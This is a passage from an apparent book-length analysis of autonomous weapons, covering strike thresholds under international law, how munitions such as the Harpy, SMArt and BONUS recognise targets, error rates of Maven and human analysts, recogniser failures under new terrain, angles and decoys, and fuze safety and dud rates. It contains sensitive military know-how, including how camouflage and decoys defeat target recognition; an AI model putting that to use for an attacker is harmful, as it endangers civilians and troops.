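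The formula can justify an attack that this rule seems to forbid. Suppose a lorry might be a missile launcher, and letting a launcher escape would be nine times as bad as destroying an innocent lorry. The formula would then justify firing whenever the chance that the lorry is a launcher exceeds 10 per cent. The law allows some weighing of civilian harm, and American doctrine has put numbers on it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses one of them, the non-combatant casualty value, as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. But that weighing belongs to proportionality, which concerns bystanders near a valid target and does not help to decide whether the target is valid.

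The usual reply is that any threshold implies a trade-off between wrong strikes and missed targets, whether or not the designers intend one. Setting the threshold at a 95 per cent probability that an object is a target implies that a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target. A weapon that required certainty would never fire. Governments do not read the treaty as requiring certainty either. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information, and that the presumption does not override commanders' duty to protect their troops.

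The reply is correct that every threshold implies some weighting of the harm from a mistaken strike against the military gain from a correct one, but that does not make every weighting lawful. One way to reconcile the two positions is to set a minimum probability that no military gain can lower, and to use the weighting only to decide how far above it the threshold should be. In the launcher example, such a minimum would forbid the strike at 10 per cent. The protocol does not give the minimum as a number, so somebody in a ministry or a company has to choose one.

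### Radars, armour, ships and people

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by building a weapon that attacks only one kind of object. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites a survey of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets on their own, and another 50 recognised targets for an operator, who decided whether to attack. Those 49 generally recognised targets by the simple signatures of objects such as missiles, aircraft or radars. Almost all worked under human supervision, and armed forces mostly used them at sea or around bases, where few civilians were nearby.

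Radars are the easiest targets to identify because they give off radio signals in recognisable patterns. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, homes in on those signals. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous", and IAI advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is. It is an autonomous weapon by the American definition because no operator selects the particular radar.

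Like the Harpy, the American HARM missile attacks radars, but it has much less time to search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* reports that a HARM has about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles between launch and detonation, while a Harpy has 2.5 hours and more than 300 miles. A crew that fires a HARM at a radar it has just located can be fairly sure which radar the missile will hit. During the Harpy's longer flight, other radars may switch on and people may move in beside them. Brookings compares weapons like the Harpy to airborne mines.

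The Harpy attacks only emitting radars, so it cannot target anything that stays silent, including launchers and command vehicles parked beside a radar that is switched off. This matters less than it seems, because a silent radar cannot guide missiles. A more serious limit is that the Harpy cannot tell from a radar's signal whether bystanders are nearby, because a radar beside a block of flats emits the same pulses as one in the desert. According to IAI, the later Mini Harpy also has a camera, so it can attack targets that emit nothing. Janes quotes the company as saying that operators can stop its attack at any stage, though IAI also offers a fully autonomous mode.

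Armoured vehicles are harder to distinguish because ordinary lorries and diggers are similar in size and engine heat. Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, each release two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they descend. Jenzen-Jones (2021) explains in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* that the warhead fires only at an object that matches a stored profile. In BONUS, a laser scanner checks the shape and an infrared sensor checks the heat, and both must match. A submunition that finds no match destroys itself. Ukraine's forces have fired SMArt shells in the present war (The Armourer's Bench, *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*).

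Requiring two sensors to agree can improve the whole ROC curve. Suppose each sensor has the looser rates from the invented case, accepting 90 per cent of tanks and 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and their errors are independent. Both sensors then accept 81 per cent of the tanks and 0.04 per cent of the civilian vehicles, so almost 99 per cent of strikes are correct. The stricter threshold accepts fewer tanks (70 per cent) and more civilian vehicles (0.2 per cent). In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a large lorry with a hot engine may produce tank-like readings on both sensors.

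The small search area helps too. According to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*, the two submunitions search up to 32,000 square metres, about the area of a circle 100 metres in radius. The drones that chased the scattered tank formation had to search an area nearly 10,000 times as large. Gunners with good information can choose a patch of ground where almost every vehicle is military, and that high base rate makes up for a mediocre recogniser. In northern Iraq in 2003, an American air controller requested 16 bombs with similar submunitions against Iraqi forces along a four-kilometre ridge. He praised the results highly, though in a publication by the manufacturer.

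Jenzen-Jones warns that older submunitions still in service have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles. A narrow target profile is safer, but it excludes ammunition lorries and pick-ups with machine guns, and an enemy who knows this can move supplies in ordinary lorries. A profile wide enough to include these vehicles would also include civilian vans. Even a perfect match does not show whether a tank is friendly or whether its crew is trying to surrender. The latest Russian submunitions can work with an identification-friend-or-foe system, which may protect friendly tanks but would not protect a surrendering crew.

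Ships are easier to detect than tanks, since a steel hull stands out against open water, but they can be harder to identify. Warships use the same sea lanes as tankers and ferries, and a hospital ship may be larger than a frigate. The LRASM, an American anti-ship missile derived from the JASSM, uses a radio receiver and an infrared seeker to find a particular warship within a group. A missile that is set to attack only known warships will spare a merchant ship that is secretly carrying troops or weapons. That restriction is usually worth it, because one mistake could sink a ferry with hundreds of passengers, and under the decision rule such severe harm calls for a very high threshold.

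Lundgren and Wood observe that machines generally identify vehicles and other equipment more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant. They add that a weapon designed to attack objects can still kill people, because many of those objects have crews. The law also treats people differently from objects, because a person's status can change in a second. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while doing so.

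In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouching beside a road, who may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A recogniser that measures only appearance would give similar scores in all four cases, so its ROC curve would lie close to the diagonal and no threshold would reliably separate the child planting a bomb from the others. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea but not in close combat on the ground. Targets are easier to find in the sky, but American Patriot batteries still misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003 and shot them down.

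In 2019 the ICRC found no autonomous weapon in use that directly attacked people without human authorisation. It described sentry weapons that find and select people automatically but need a person's approval to fire. The best-known example is the SGR-A1, a South Korean gun developed for the border with North Korea. Classification is simpler in a closed border strip because hardly anyone has a reason to be there, but a person walking across it may be a defector. Armies that restrict autonomous attack to objects avoid this problem, but they must then rely on soldiers and operator-aimed weapons to attack enemy infantry on foot.

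### How often people get it wrong

Without a recogniser, a tired person usually has to identify targets in the same images. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 per cent and that of human analysts at 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that an early version was about 80 per cent accurate after a week of combat trials. The two tests may have involved different objects and images, so the lower overall figure in the 2024 data does not show that the software got worse.

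These figures favour the analysts, but accuracy is a poor measure here. In the invented case, a recogniser that rejected all 100 vehicles would be 96 per cent accurate but miss every target. Neither report separates missed targets from false alarms, so the analysts may have done better mainly because they found more tanks or mainly because they mistook fewer cars for tanks. A proper comparison would test people and software on the same images and publish both error rates for each.

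Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. If his estimate is read as a detection rate, it is far below the 90 per cent in the invented case. His company leaves the final strike decision to an operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times.

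People make the same two errors. In 2009 Ramos was commanding a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two of their own side. Three reports that agree are strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and men who all expect the enemy on the next ridge are likely to make the same mistake. Ramos says that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and his experience supports that claim better than it supports his view that a person should still decide.

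In other cases the mistake is made before the recogniser or the operator is involved. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials blamed analysts for missing changes in satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. By that account, an analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Investigators also listed hurried targeting and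 heavy reliance on AI among the failures.

The two accounts agree that the target record was out of date but differ over how much the software contributed. Better target recognition in the missile would probably not have saved the school, because it would have found a building where the record placed one. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have saved it, as Albergotti suggests, if someone had asked for the comparison.

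No one knows whether machine recognition has reduced civilian deaths overall. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, finds no evidence that it did so in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017 and harm to civilians then increased. But the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. If software halves the share of wrong strikes but lets an army attack three times as many targets, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

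## Target recognition outside test conditions

The calculations with 4 tanks and 96 civilian vehicles used fixed detection and false-alarm rates, but in practice both vary with place and time. Suppose that on a test range in summer, a recogniser detects 90 per cent of the tanks and accepts 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles as targets. In a town in winter, the same software might detect only 60 per cent of the tanks and accept 6 per cent of the civilian vehicles. It would then accept 2.4 tanks and 5.8 civilian vehicles on average, and the share of correct strikes would fall from 65 to 29 per cent. The winter figures are invented, but researchers have measured drops at least as steep.

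Robustness is how well a recogniser maintains its performance when conditions differ from those of training and test. It differs from accuracy because a recogniser can score well on its test images and badly in snow. A new threshold cannot restore robustness, because in the winter town missed targets and false alarms both became more frequent and the whole ROC curve moved towards the diagonal.

### How a high score collapses

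A weapon's training images cover only some of the conditions it will meet. Armies have many pictures of some targets from some angles and hardly any of others. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that a car company can photograph pedestrians from every side, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get.

Training adjusts the software until it can separate the classes in the training images, using any feature that helps. If most of the tanks stood on grass and most of the lorries on tarmac, grass becomes evidence for a tank. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. In a new place, the shortcut disappears or points to the wrong class, so a lorry parked on grass looks more like a tank.

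In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested whether a network could identify military vehicles from the ground around them. He used MSTAR, a public American collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles. SAR builds a picture of the ground from echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on MSTAR. Shaya blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing.

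In the reverse test, which kept the vehicle but removed most of the ground, the network scored 98.5 per cent. The vehicle or the ground alone is enough for a high score, so a buyer who sees only the 99 per cent score cannot tell which one the software relies on.

### New ground, new angles, new cameras

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows a harder test with a newer collection of radar images, taken from a drone, of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on the images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it on those from a city, a factory and woodland. It identified the vehicle correctly in 96.8 per cent of held-out images from the training terrain and 22.8 per cent of images from the new terrain. The first figure is probably too high, because some held-out images may be near-copies of training images, but that cannot account for a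 gap of 74 points.

The background explains part of the gap. A network given only the ground scored 76 per cent on familiar terrain and 7 per cent on new terrain. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent on new terrain, better than one given the whole image. However, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points, so a designer who stops a network relying on the background still has most of the gap to close. Much of the rest probably comes from changes in how the vehicles themselves appear. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and trees can block some of a vehicle's radar echo and add echoes of their own.

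Viewing angle matters about as much. Shaya trained networks on a fixed number of images from certain downward angles and tested them at other angles. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the images over more training angles did not help. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

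Results from Liu and colleagues largely rule out smaller training sets as the reason networks do badly in such tests when the radar's angle changes. They trained networks on 24,361 images in each of two tests. The best network scored 85 per cent when only the polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) changed, but the best score was 43 per cent when the radar looked down more steeply than in training.

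These accuracies are not detection rates for a weapon, because telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, and confusing two models of lorry may not matter to a gunner. The drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but his result on new terrain is within the range that Liu and colleagues found for other networks.

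Cameras have the same difficulty. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested software that detects small drones in thermal images, a task for air defence. They trained the same detector on different public datasets and tested each version on all of them. On the largest dataset, 3 per cent of detections were false when the detector was trained on that dataset, and as many as 76 per cent were false when it was trained on another. Even the version trained on the largest dataset missed 54 per cent of its drones at the chosen threshold.

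The detector's miss rate depended heavily on the scene. It missed 12 per cent of drones against water, 22 per cent against sky, and about two thirds in scenes with buildings or city streets. Scenes with buildings made up 43 per cent of the training images, so a lack of examples was not the main cause. When a drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent, though such drones may also have been harder to see for other reasons. In one sequence, the camera automatically adjusted its contrast and the detector lost a drone that was still visible in the image.

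*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports the most directly military of these experiments, which is also the hardest to interpret. A group from European research institutes and arms companies ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and snowy Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without telling a battle tank from a bus. The best reached an average precision of about 29 per cent, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections.

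The group did not train a detector on similar military footage, so the study shows that the score was low but not how much higher such a detector would have scored. Some of the errors that lowered the score were also harmless, since a detector could lose marks for drawing a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an army can take good civilian software and use it on a battlefield as it is.

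### Confidence that does not travel

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition system that was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. The developers had given it images from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. It then received images from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it is unclear which change caused the poor accuracy. Simpson also gave only rough figures. Later radar experiments are better evidence because they vary one condition at a time, and they show that a change of angle alone can cut accuracy to a similar level.

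The gap between 25 and 90 per cent is a failure of calibration. A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, about 60 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.6 should be right (*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, 2025). Developers can often achieve this on familiar images by comparing scores with results and rescaling the scores. But the correction is based on data from the same conditions as the test, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one set of data frequently give unreliable confidence on another. Ovadia and colleagues found that several popular, more elaborate methods of estimating uncertainty also became markedly less well calibrated when the data changed, according to the summary in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground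 Truth* (2026).

A recogniser's confidence scores can become wrong when the proportion of targets changes, even if every vehicle looks as it did in training. If the recogniser is perfectly calibrated on a range where half the vehicles are targets, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a target. On a road where 4 vehicles in 100 are targets, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 24, or a probability of 27 per cent. A commander who treats a score of 0.9 as sufficient would therefore fire at some vehicles that are probably civilian.

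Another cause of error is that an ordinary classifier must choose from a closed list of labels. Shaya tested the effect with an image library that deliberately covered some vehicles poorly. Thirty types had training images at two angles, 45 degrees apart, and ten types had images only at the first. At the second angle, the network recognised the thirty well-covered types 69 per cent of the time and the other ten only 9 per cent of the time. It labelled almost 90 per cent of the images of those ten as a well-covered type, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although he counted only wrong names and reported no confidence scores. An operator who saw the software work well at this angle would have little reason to doubt the name on her screen.

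### An enemy who chooses the conditions

An enemy can deliberately try to make the software misidentify targets, so the errors will be distributed differently from those caused by snow or fog, which occur regardless of the software's weaknesses.

Random errors tend to cancel out over several independent looks at the same object, but errors caused by a decoy do not, because the decoy has the features that the recogniser responds to. Every further look repeats the first error. Every other weapon with the same software is likely to repeat it as well, which makes deception a common-mode failure.

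Decoys also make the false-alarm rate a poor guide, because testers measure it on ordinary lorries and cars, while decoys are built to look like targets. In the invented case, 94 per cent of strikes at the stricter setting were correct. If the enemy adds ten decoys that the recogniser accepts as often as real tanks, seven draw a strike and the share of correct strikes falls to 28 per cent. Most of these mistakes only waste weapons, but a strike can kill people who live near the decoys.

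Camouflage causes systematic misses. Armies hide their most valuable equipment most carefully, so an average detection rate overstates how often target-recognition software finds it. Ihor Matviyuk's Ukrainian company put the yield of automatic targeting at less than half of all targets, but he said in an article carried by Air Force Times that it is effective in massive offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged.

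Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* covers a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in which Arthur Holland Michel argues that combat data will always vary more than the sample used to build and check a system. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake, but they have no warning of errors that testing missed, and an adversary has every incentive to look for those.

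### Adding sensors, narrowing the task

Different sensors fail in different conditions, so a weapon with two kinds is harder to blind or mislead than a weapon with one. Infrared cameras, for example, need less light than ordinary ones but have their own weaknesses. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes how infrared images of vehicles vary with weather, place, altitude and sensor.

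The benefit of a second sensor depends on what the weapon does when the two disagree. Suppose an ordinary camera and a heat camera each accept 90 per cent of tanks and 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets, with independent errors. One morning the tanks are as warm as the ground, and the heat camera detects only 35 per cent of them. If both sensors must agree, the weapon accepts about 32 per cent of the tanks. If either is enough, it accepts about 94 per cent of the tanks but also 4 per cent of the civilian vehicles. With 24 civilian vehicles for every tank, about half its strikes would then be wrong. Requiring agreement therefore protects bystanders but causes more missions to fail. The second sensor also adds weight and cost, and its software needs its own training images.

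Designers can also restrict the weapon to conditions in which its recogniser works. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested was far more useful over water than over a town, so designers might let an air-defence system with that software act on its detections at sea but not among buildings. They could also limit a radar-guided weapon to attacking from angles close to those in its image library. The ICRC says that limits on task, area, time and surroundings make the consequences of an autonomous system more predictable.

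Limiting a weapon to a narrow class of targets, such as a single type of radar, reduces the variety its recogniser has to handle. Confining it to certain places has a drawback, because an enemy can stay in the towns where the weapon is not allowed to attack.

### Declining to engage

A weapon can also hold its fire when the scene looks unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this selective classification. The software calculates a second score for how familiar or reliable the input seems and withholds its answer if that score is too low. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains that many of these scores come from methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

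The check is useful only if it withholds a larger share of wrong identifications than of correct ones. In the winter town, the recogniser accepted 2.4 tanks and 5.8 civilian vehicles. A check that withheld half of these at random would leave 1.2 tanks and 2.9 civilian vehicles, so the share of correct strikes would still be 29 per cent. Withholding half of the tanks but nine tenths of the civilian vehicles would raise that share to 68 per cent.

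Even a good check costs missions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the tension between coverage, the share of cases in which the software gives an answer, and accuracy on those cases. For a weapon, lower coverage means lower mission reliability. The invented loitering munition completed 62 per cent of its missions. Declining adds another step to its chain, and the product shrinks accordingly:

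| Share of valid targets declined | Mission reliability |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% |

Sending more drones may not make up for those that don't fire, because fog that stops one drone from firing will probably stop others with the same software. An enemy also benefits from anything that makes its vehicles look unfamiliar.

Shaya suggests a simple check that compares the radar's viewing angle with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle, and passes the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The weapon already has the viewing angle, so the check doesn't require a better network. It would catch the kind of change that defeated the Air Force system in 2021, but would miss new camouflage seen from a familiar angle. It also works only if an analyst is available and has time to look at the image.

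### Retraining in the field

The most obvious remedy is to collect images from the new conditions and train the recogniser again. It can work, but it may damage performance elsewhere. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian drone pictures of Chinese cities. One of them improved from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent average precision on military footage from the air and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on footage from the ground. (All the air footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the place may have mattered as well as the view.)

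Retraining a recogniser with new images of only some vehicle types can make it worse at recognising the others. In Shaya's experiment, a network trained without any images from a new angle recognised vehicles from that angle 22 per cent of the time. When thirty of the forty types had images from that angle, the network recognised the other ten only 9 per cent of the time. An army that quickly adds pictures of enemy tanks in snow, but none of local tractors in snow, could therefore make its recogniser more likely to classify a tractor as a tank.

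Liu and colleagues needed nearly two years to gather a complete set, including six months of collection by eight people and about four months of labelling by fourteen more. They could park the vehicles wherever they liked. Units at the front may collect pictures faster, but they often cannot confirm what a burnt-out vehicle was, and a wrong label then becomes part of the next version. Each new version also needs testing before anyone can rely on it.

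Artificial images can fill some gaps in training data. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative software to produce labelled aerial pictures of places missing from the original training data, and improved detection by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original data alone. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) applies the idea to camouflage, adding artificial patterns to photographs of 15 types of military vehicle because real pictures of camouflaged vehicles are hard to collect. This prepares a recogniser for the camouflage patterns its developers thought of, but an enemy may use others.

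Even with these remedies, a weapon must still be able to hold its fire. A loitering munition that has not attacked any target is still in the air with a warhead and a draining battery, so its designers must decide in advance what it does next.

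## Fail-safe behaviour in a device built to explode

Of every 100 of the invented loitering munitions, 38 fail: 5 stay on the launcher, 9 or 10 come down on the way, 8 or 9 arrive but acquire no target, 11 or 12 miss, and 3 hit without exploding. If the recogniser also rejects 30 per cent of the targets it acquires, another 23 drones do not attack, which leaves nearly a third of all the drones circling with an intact warhead and nothing to attack.

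A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going into a safe state, as a lift does when its brakes grip the rails after a cable breaks. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, as an airliner does after losing one engine. A fail-deadly system attacks when something breaks or goes silent. That term comes from nuclear strategy. A government may want its missiles to launch even after an enemy has destroyed its headquarters, because the threat of retaliation may deter the enemy from striking first.

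A single weapon can combine these behaviours. After a fault, its fuze may stay unarmed while its flight computer switches to a backup and the weapon flies on. If a munition completes its dive after losing radio contact, it is fail-operational for the commander but closer to fail-deadly for a family that has just driven up beside the target.

### Safe for whom

*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes a safety review that the American armed forces require for every munition they may use in joint operations. The review covers storage, handling, transport and use over the weapon's whole life, and the criteria for safety change during that time.

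| Phase | Safe behaviour | Who is safer | Who is still at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and transport | Do not arm | Handlers and neighbours | Almost nobody |
| Launch | Do not arm until well clear | The launch crew | Troops who needed the strike |
| Flight | Fall inert | People within range of an explosion | People directly below, and whoever finds the wreck |
| Flight | Self-destruct in the air | Whoever would have found the wreck | People under the blast and fragments |
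| Flight | Divert to an empty place | People near the target | Anyone who is in that place after all |
| Flight | Return | People near the target | People along the route, and the crew that recovers the weapon |
| After a failed attack | Self-destruct or deactivate on the ground | Civilians who come by later | People nearby when it explodes, or clearance teams who cannot tell that it is dead |

Before launch, the safe choice is to keep the warhead from exploding. In flight, every option shifts the danger to someone else. A 12-kilogram drone falling at 50 metres a second has about as much energy as a one-tonne car at 20 kilometres an hour, so it can kill a person even if its warhead stays inert. If the drone destroys itself in the air instead, it leaves no live warhead on the ground, but its fragments fall over a wider area.

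The best fallback depends on where the weapon is. Over open sea, self-destruction harms almost nobody and keeps the weapon out of enemy hands. Over a town, flying to open ground is usually better. Planners can choose a fallback for each mission, but they rely on maps that may be out of date, and refugees may have moved into a field marked as empty.

Returning also uses up search time. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes and its target area is 10 minutes away. It can search for 30 minutes on a one-way mission, but only 20 if it has to keep enough battery to come back. A unit that wants its unused drones back therefore gives up a third of its search time.

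The fault may rule out some of the options. A drone that has lost track of its position cannot reliably divert or return, and one with a dead battery cannot do either. Designers therefore need to rank the options, and the last resort should depend on as little working equipment as possible.

### How a fuze stays safe

The fuze sets off the warhead, but it prevents an explosion until it has armed. American fuze designers follow the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-1316. The current edition is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), which the department confirmed in February 2023 with *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). The NATO counterpart is STANAG 4187.

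The previous American edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires that the arming sequence start only as a consequence of an intentional launch. Before arming starts, no single fault may defeat the safety system, and the system must not be vulnerable to common-mode failures. Once arming has begun, the system may be vulnerable to single faults only near the end of the arming delay, and for the shortest possible time.

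MIL-STD-1316E also allows at most one fuze in a million to arm or explode before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence. For munitions fired from a tube, at most one fuze in 10,000 may arm before the munition leaves the tube. If the fuzes in Germany's planned order of 4,350 HX-2 drones just met the one-in-a-million limit, there would be about a 0.4 per cent chance that at least one would arm or explode before launch.

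These limits come from edition E and may have changed in edition F. Janow (2012), then chairman of the US Army's fuze safety board, previewed edition F in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. His summary of the changes covers safety logic, software and electrical tests but not the failure limits, which suggests that they stayed the same. But the department published the final text five years later and may have revised it in the meantime. In 2012 a fuze had to meet both edition E and NATO's STANAG 4187 to satisfy all requirements. Janow's group planned to include the NATO requirements in edition F and add some of its own.

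Both editions rely on independent safety features, and Janow gives the minimum as two. Suppose that each of two features wrongly allows arming once in 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. Now add one shared cause, such as a flooded depot, that defeats both features once in 100,000 cases. The combined risk rises to about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. (Janow calls this a common-cause failure and uses "common-mode" for parts that fail in the same manner, whatever the cause.)

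Designers can make shared causes rarer by having the features respond to different physical conditions. In Janow's preview, a fuze may arm only after it has sensed conditions that occur during and after launch. A crate that falls off a lorry may receive a jolt like that of a launch, but the fall doesn't reproduce the conditions of flight.

Another of Janow's requirements, especially important for weapons with a recogniser, is that designers separate control of the safety features from the weapon's other functions. A faulty recogniser can then still select the wrong vehicle, but it cannot arm a drone that is still on the lorry. Where designers cannot achieve this separation, the software involved counts as part of the fuze and must meet the same standard. Nobody knows how to show that a large neural network fails less than once in a million cases, which is a strong reason to keep it separate.

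Fuze safety keeps the warhead from exploding too early or in the wrong hands, but it does not protect the driver of a vehicle selected by mistake.

### What each interlock costs

An interlock is a safeguard that blocks an action until a condition is met. A fuze's safety features are interlocks, and so is a rule that a missile must pass a self-test before the aircraft can launch it. Every interlock can fail by allowing the action when it should block it, or by blocking the action when it should allow it.

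Suppose an interlock wrongly releases once in 1,000 cases and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of real launches. Two independent interlocks reduce the risk of accidental arming from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but they also block about 4 per cent of real launches. If the invented munition's 62 per cent mission reliability did not include interlocks, adding two would lower it to about 60 per cent, and adding a third would lower it to about 58 per cent.

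If the interlocks fail independently, the third reduces the risk of accidental arming to one in a billion. With the shared cause from the earlier example, it reduces the risk only from 11 in a million to 10. A commander would give up more than one mission in 100 for almost no extra safety. The money would be better spent on finding and removing the shared cause.

Safeguards do sometimes block working weapons, as the AIM-9X missile's failed self-tests on the F/A-18 showed. A crew that leaves a working missile behind because of a faulty test has one less weapon to use. Crews are also tempted to bypass interlocks that often block working weapons, and bypassing them removes the protection.

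A fuze that wrongly stays safe also leaves an unexploded warhead where the weapon hits, for example in somebody's field.

### What a failed attack leaves behind

A munition that lands without exploding is a dud, and the dud rate is the share that do. The rate matters most for cluster munitions, which scatter many small submunitions over an area. Some American artillery shells release 72 of them. At a dud rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 such shells leave about 720 unexploded submunitions, and at 14 per cent they leave about 10,000. 100 of the invented loitering munitions leave about 3 duds at their targets, plus the 9 or 10 that come down on the way.

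Designers can add a self-destruct device, which explodes the munition after a delay if the main fuze has failed. If the main fuze fails 5 per cent of the time and the self-destruct device works in four out of five of those cases, the dud rate falls to 1 per cent. This again assumes that the failures are independent, but a submunition that lands in soft mud or tangles in a tree may never arm properly, and the same fault can stop the self-destruct device from working.

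In self-deactivation, a part that the fuze needs, such as a battery, runs down permanently, so the munition can no longer explode in the intended way. Janow's preview includes a related rule that electrically fired fuzes must lose their firing energy after their working life ends or a fault occurs. They must do so in the shortest practical time, instead of the 30 minutes that Edition E allowed. A deactivated munition is less dangerous to passers-by than a live one, but it looks the same and still contains explosive. Clearance teams therefore have to treat it as live, and a farmer may leave the field unploughed for years.

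In 2008 Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. In November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary, dropped that deadline. His policy lets senior commanders approve the use of older stocks until there are enough replacements. New purchases must either meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds. The Pentagon's Defense Standardization Program lists a separate document, JOTP-055, with criteria for these features. The 2017 policy has no end date, and the Pentagon had not published a successor by mid-2025.

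The change is easier to defend for new weapons than for old ones. A submunition that reliably becomes inert within minutes may endanger fewer people than one with a dud rate just under 1 per cent whose duds stay live for decades. But Shanahan's policy also allows continued use of older submunitions that have neither the low dud rate nor the features.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which more than 100 countries, but not the United States, have joined, uses design criteria instead of a percentage. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The BONUS and SMArt shells, which carry two submunitions each, were designed this way.

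One advantage of a rule based on features is that inspectors can check whether a feature is there, whereas a dud rate depends on who measures it and where. Supporters of Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct device, claimed a dud rate of about 1 per cent or less. In a 2007 study for Norwegian People's Aid, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern put the rate in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war at about 10 per cent. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, the Pentagon said their dud rate was no higher than 2.35 per cent. The New York Times reported that the shells contained older submunitions with a known failure rate of 14 per cent or more.

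Such gaps arise partly from the ground. Testers often use hard, flat ranges, where a submunition hits squarely and staff can find every dud. In war the same submunition may land in mud, snow or an orchard after years in storage. Field counts also contain errors, because clearance teams may not know how many shells landed and may miss duds under rubble, but a tenfold gap like the one for the M85 is too large for counting errors to explain. The M85 also shows that knowing a submunition has a self-destruct device is little help in judging how often the device works.

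### The gun at Lohatla

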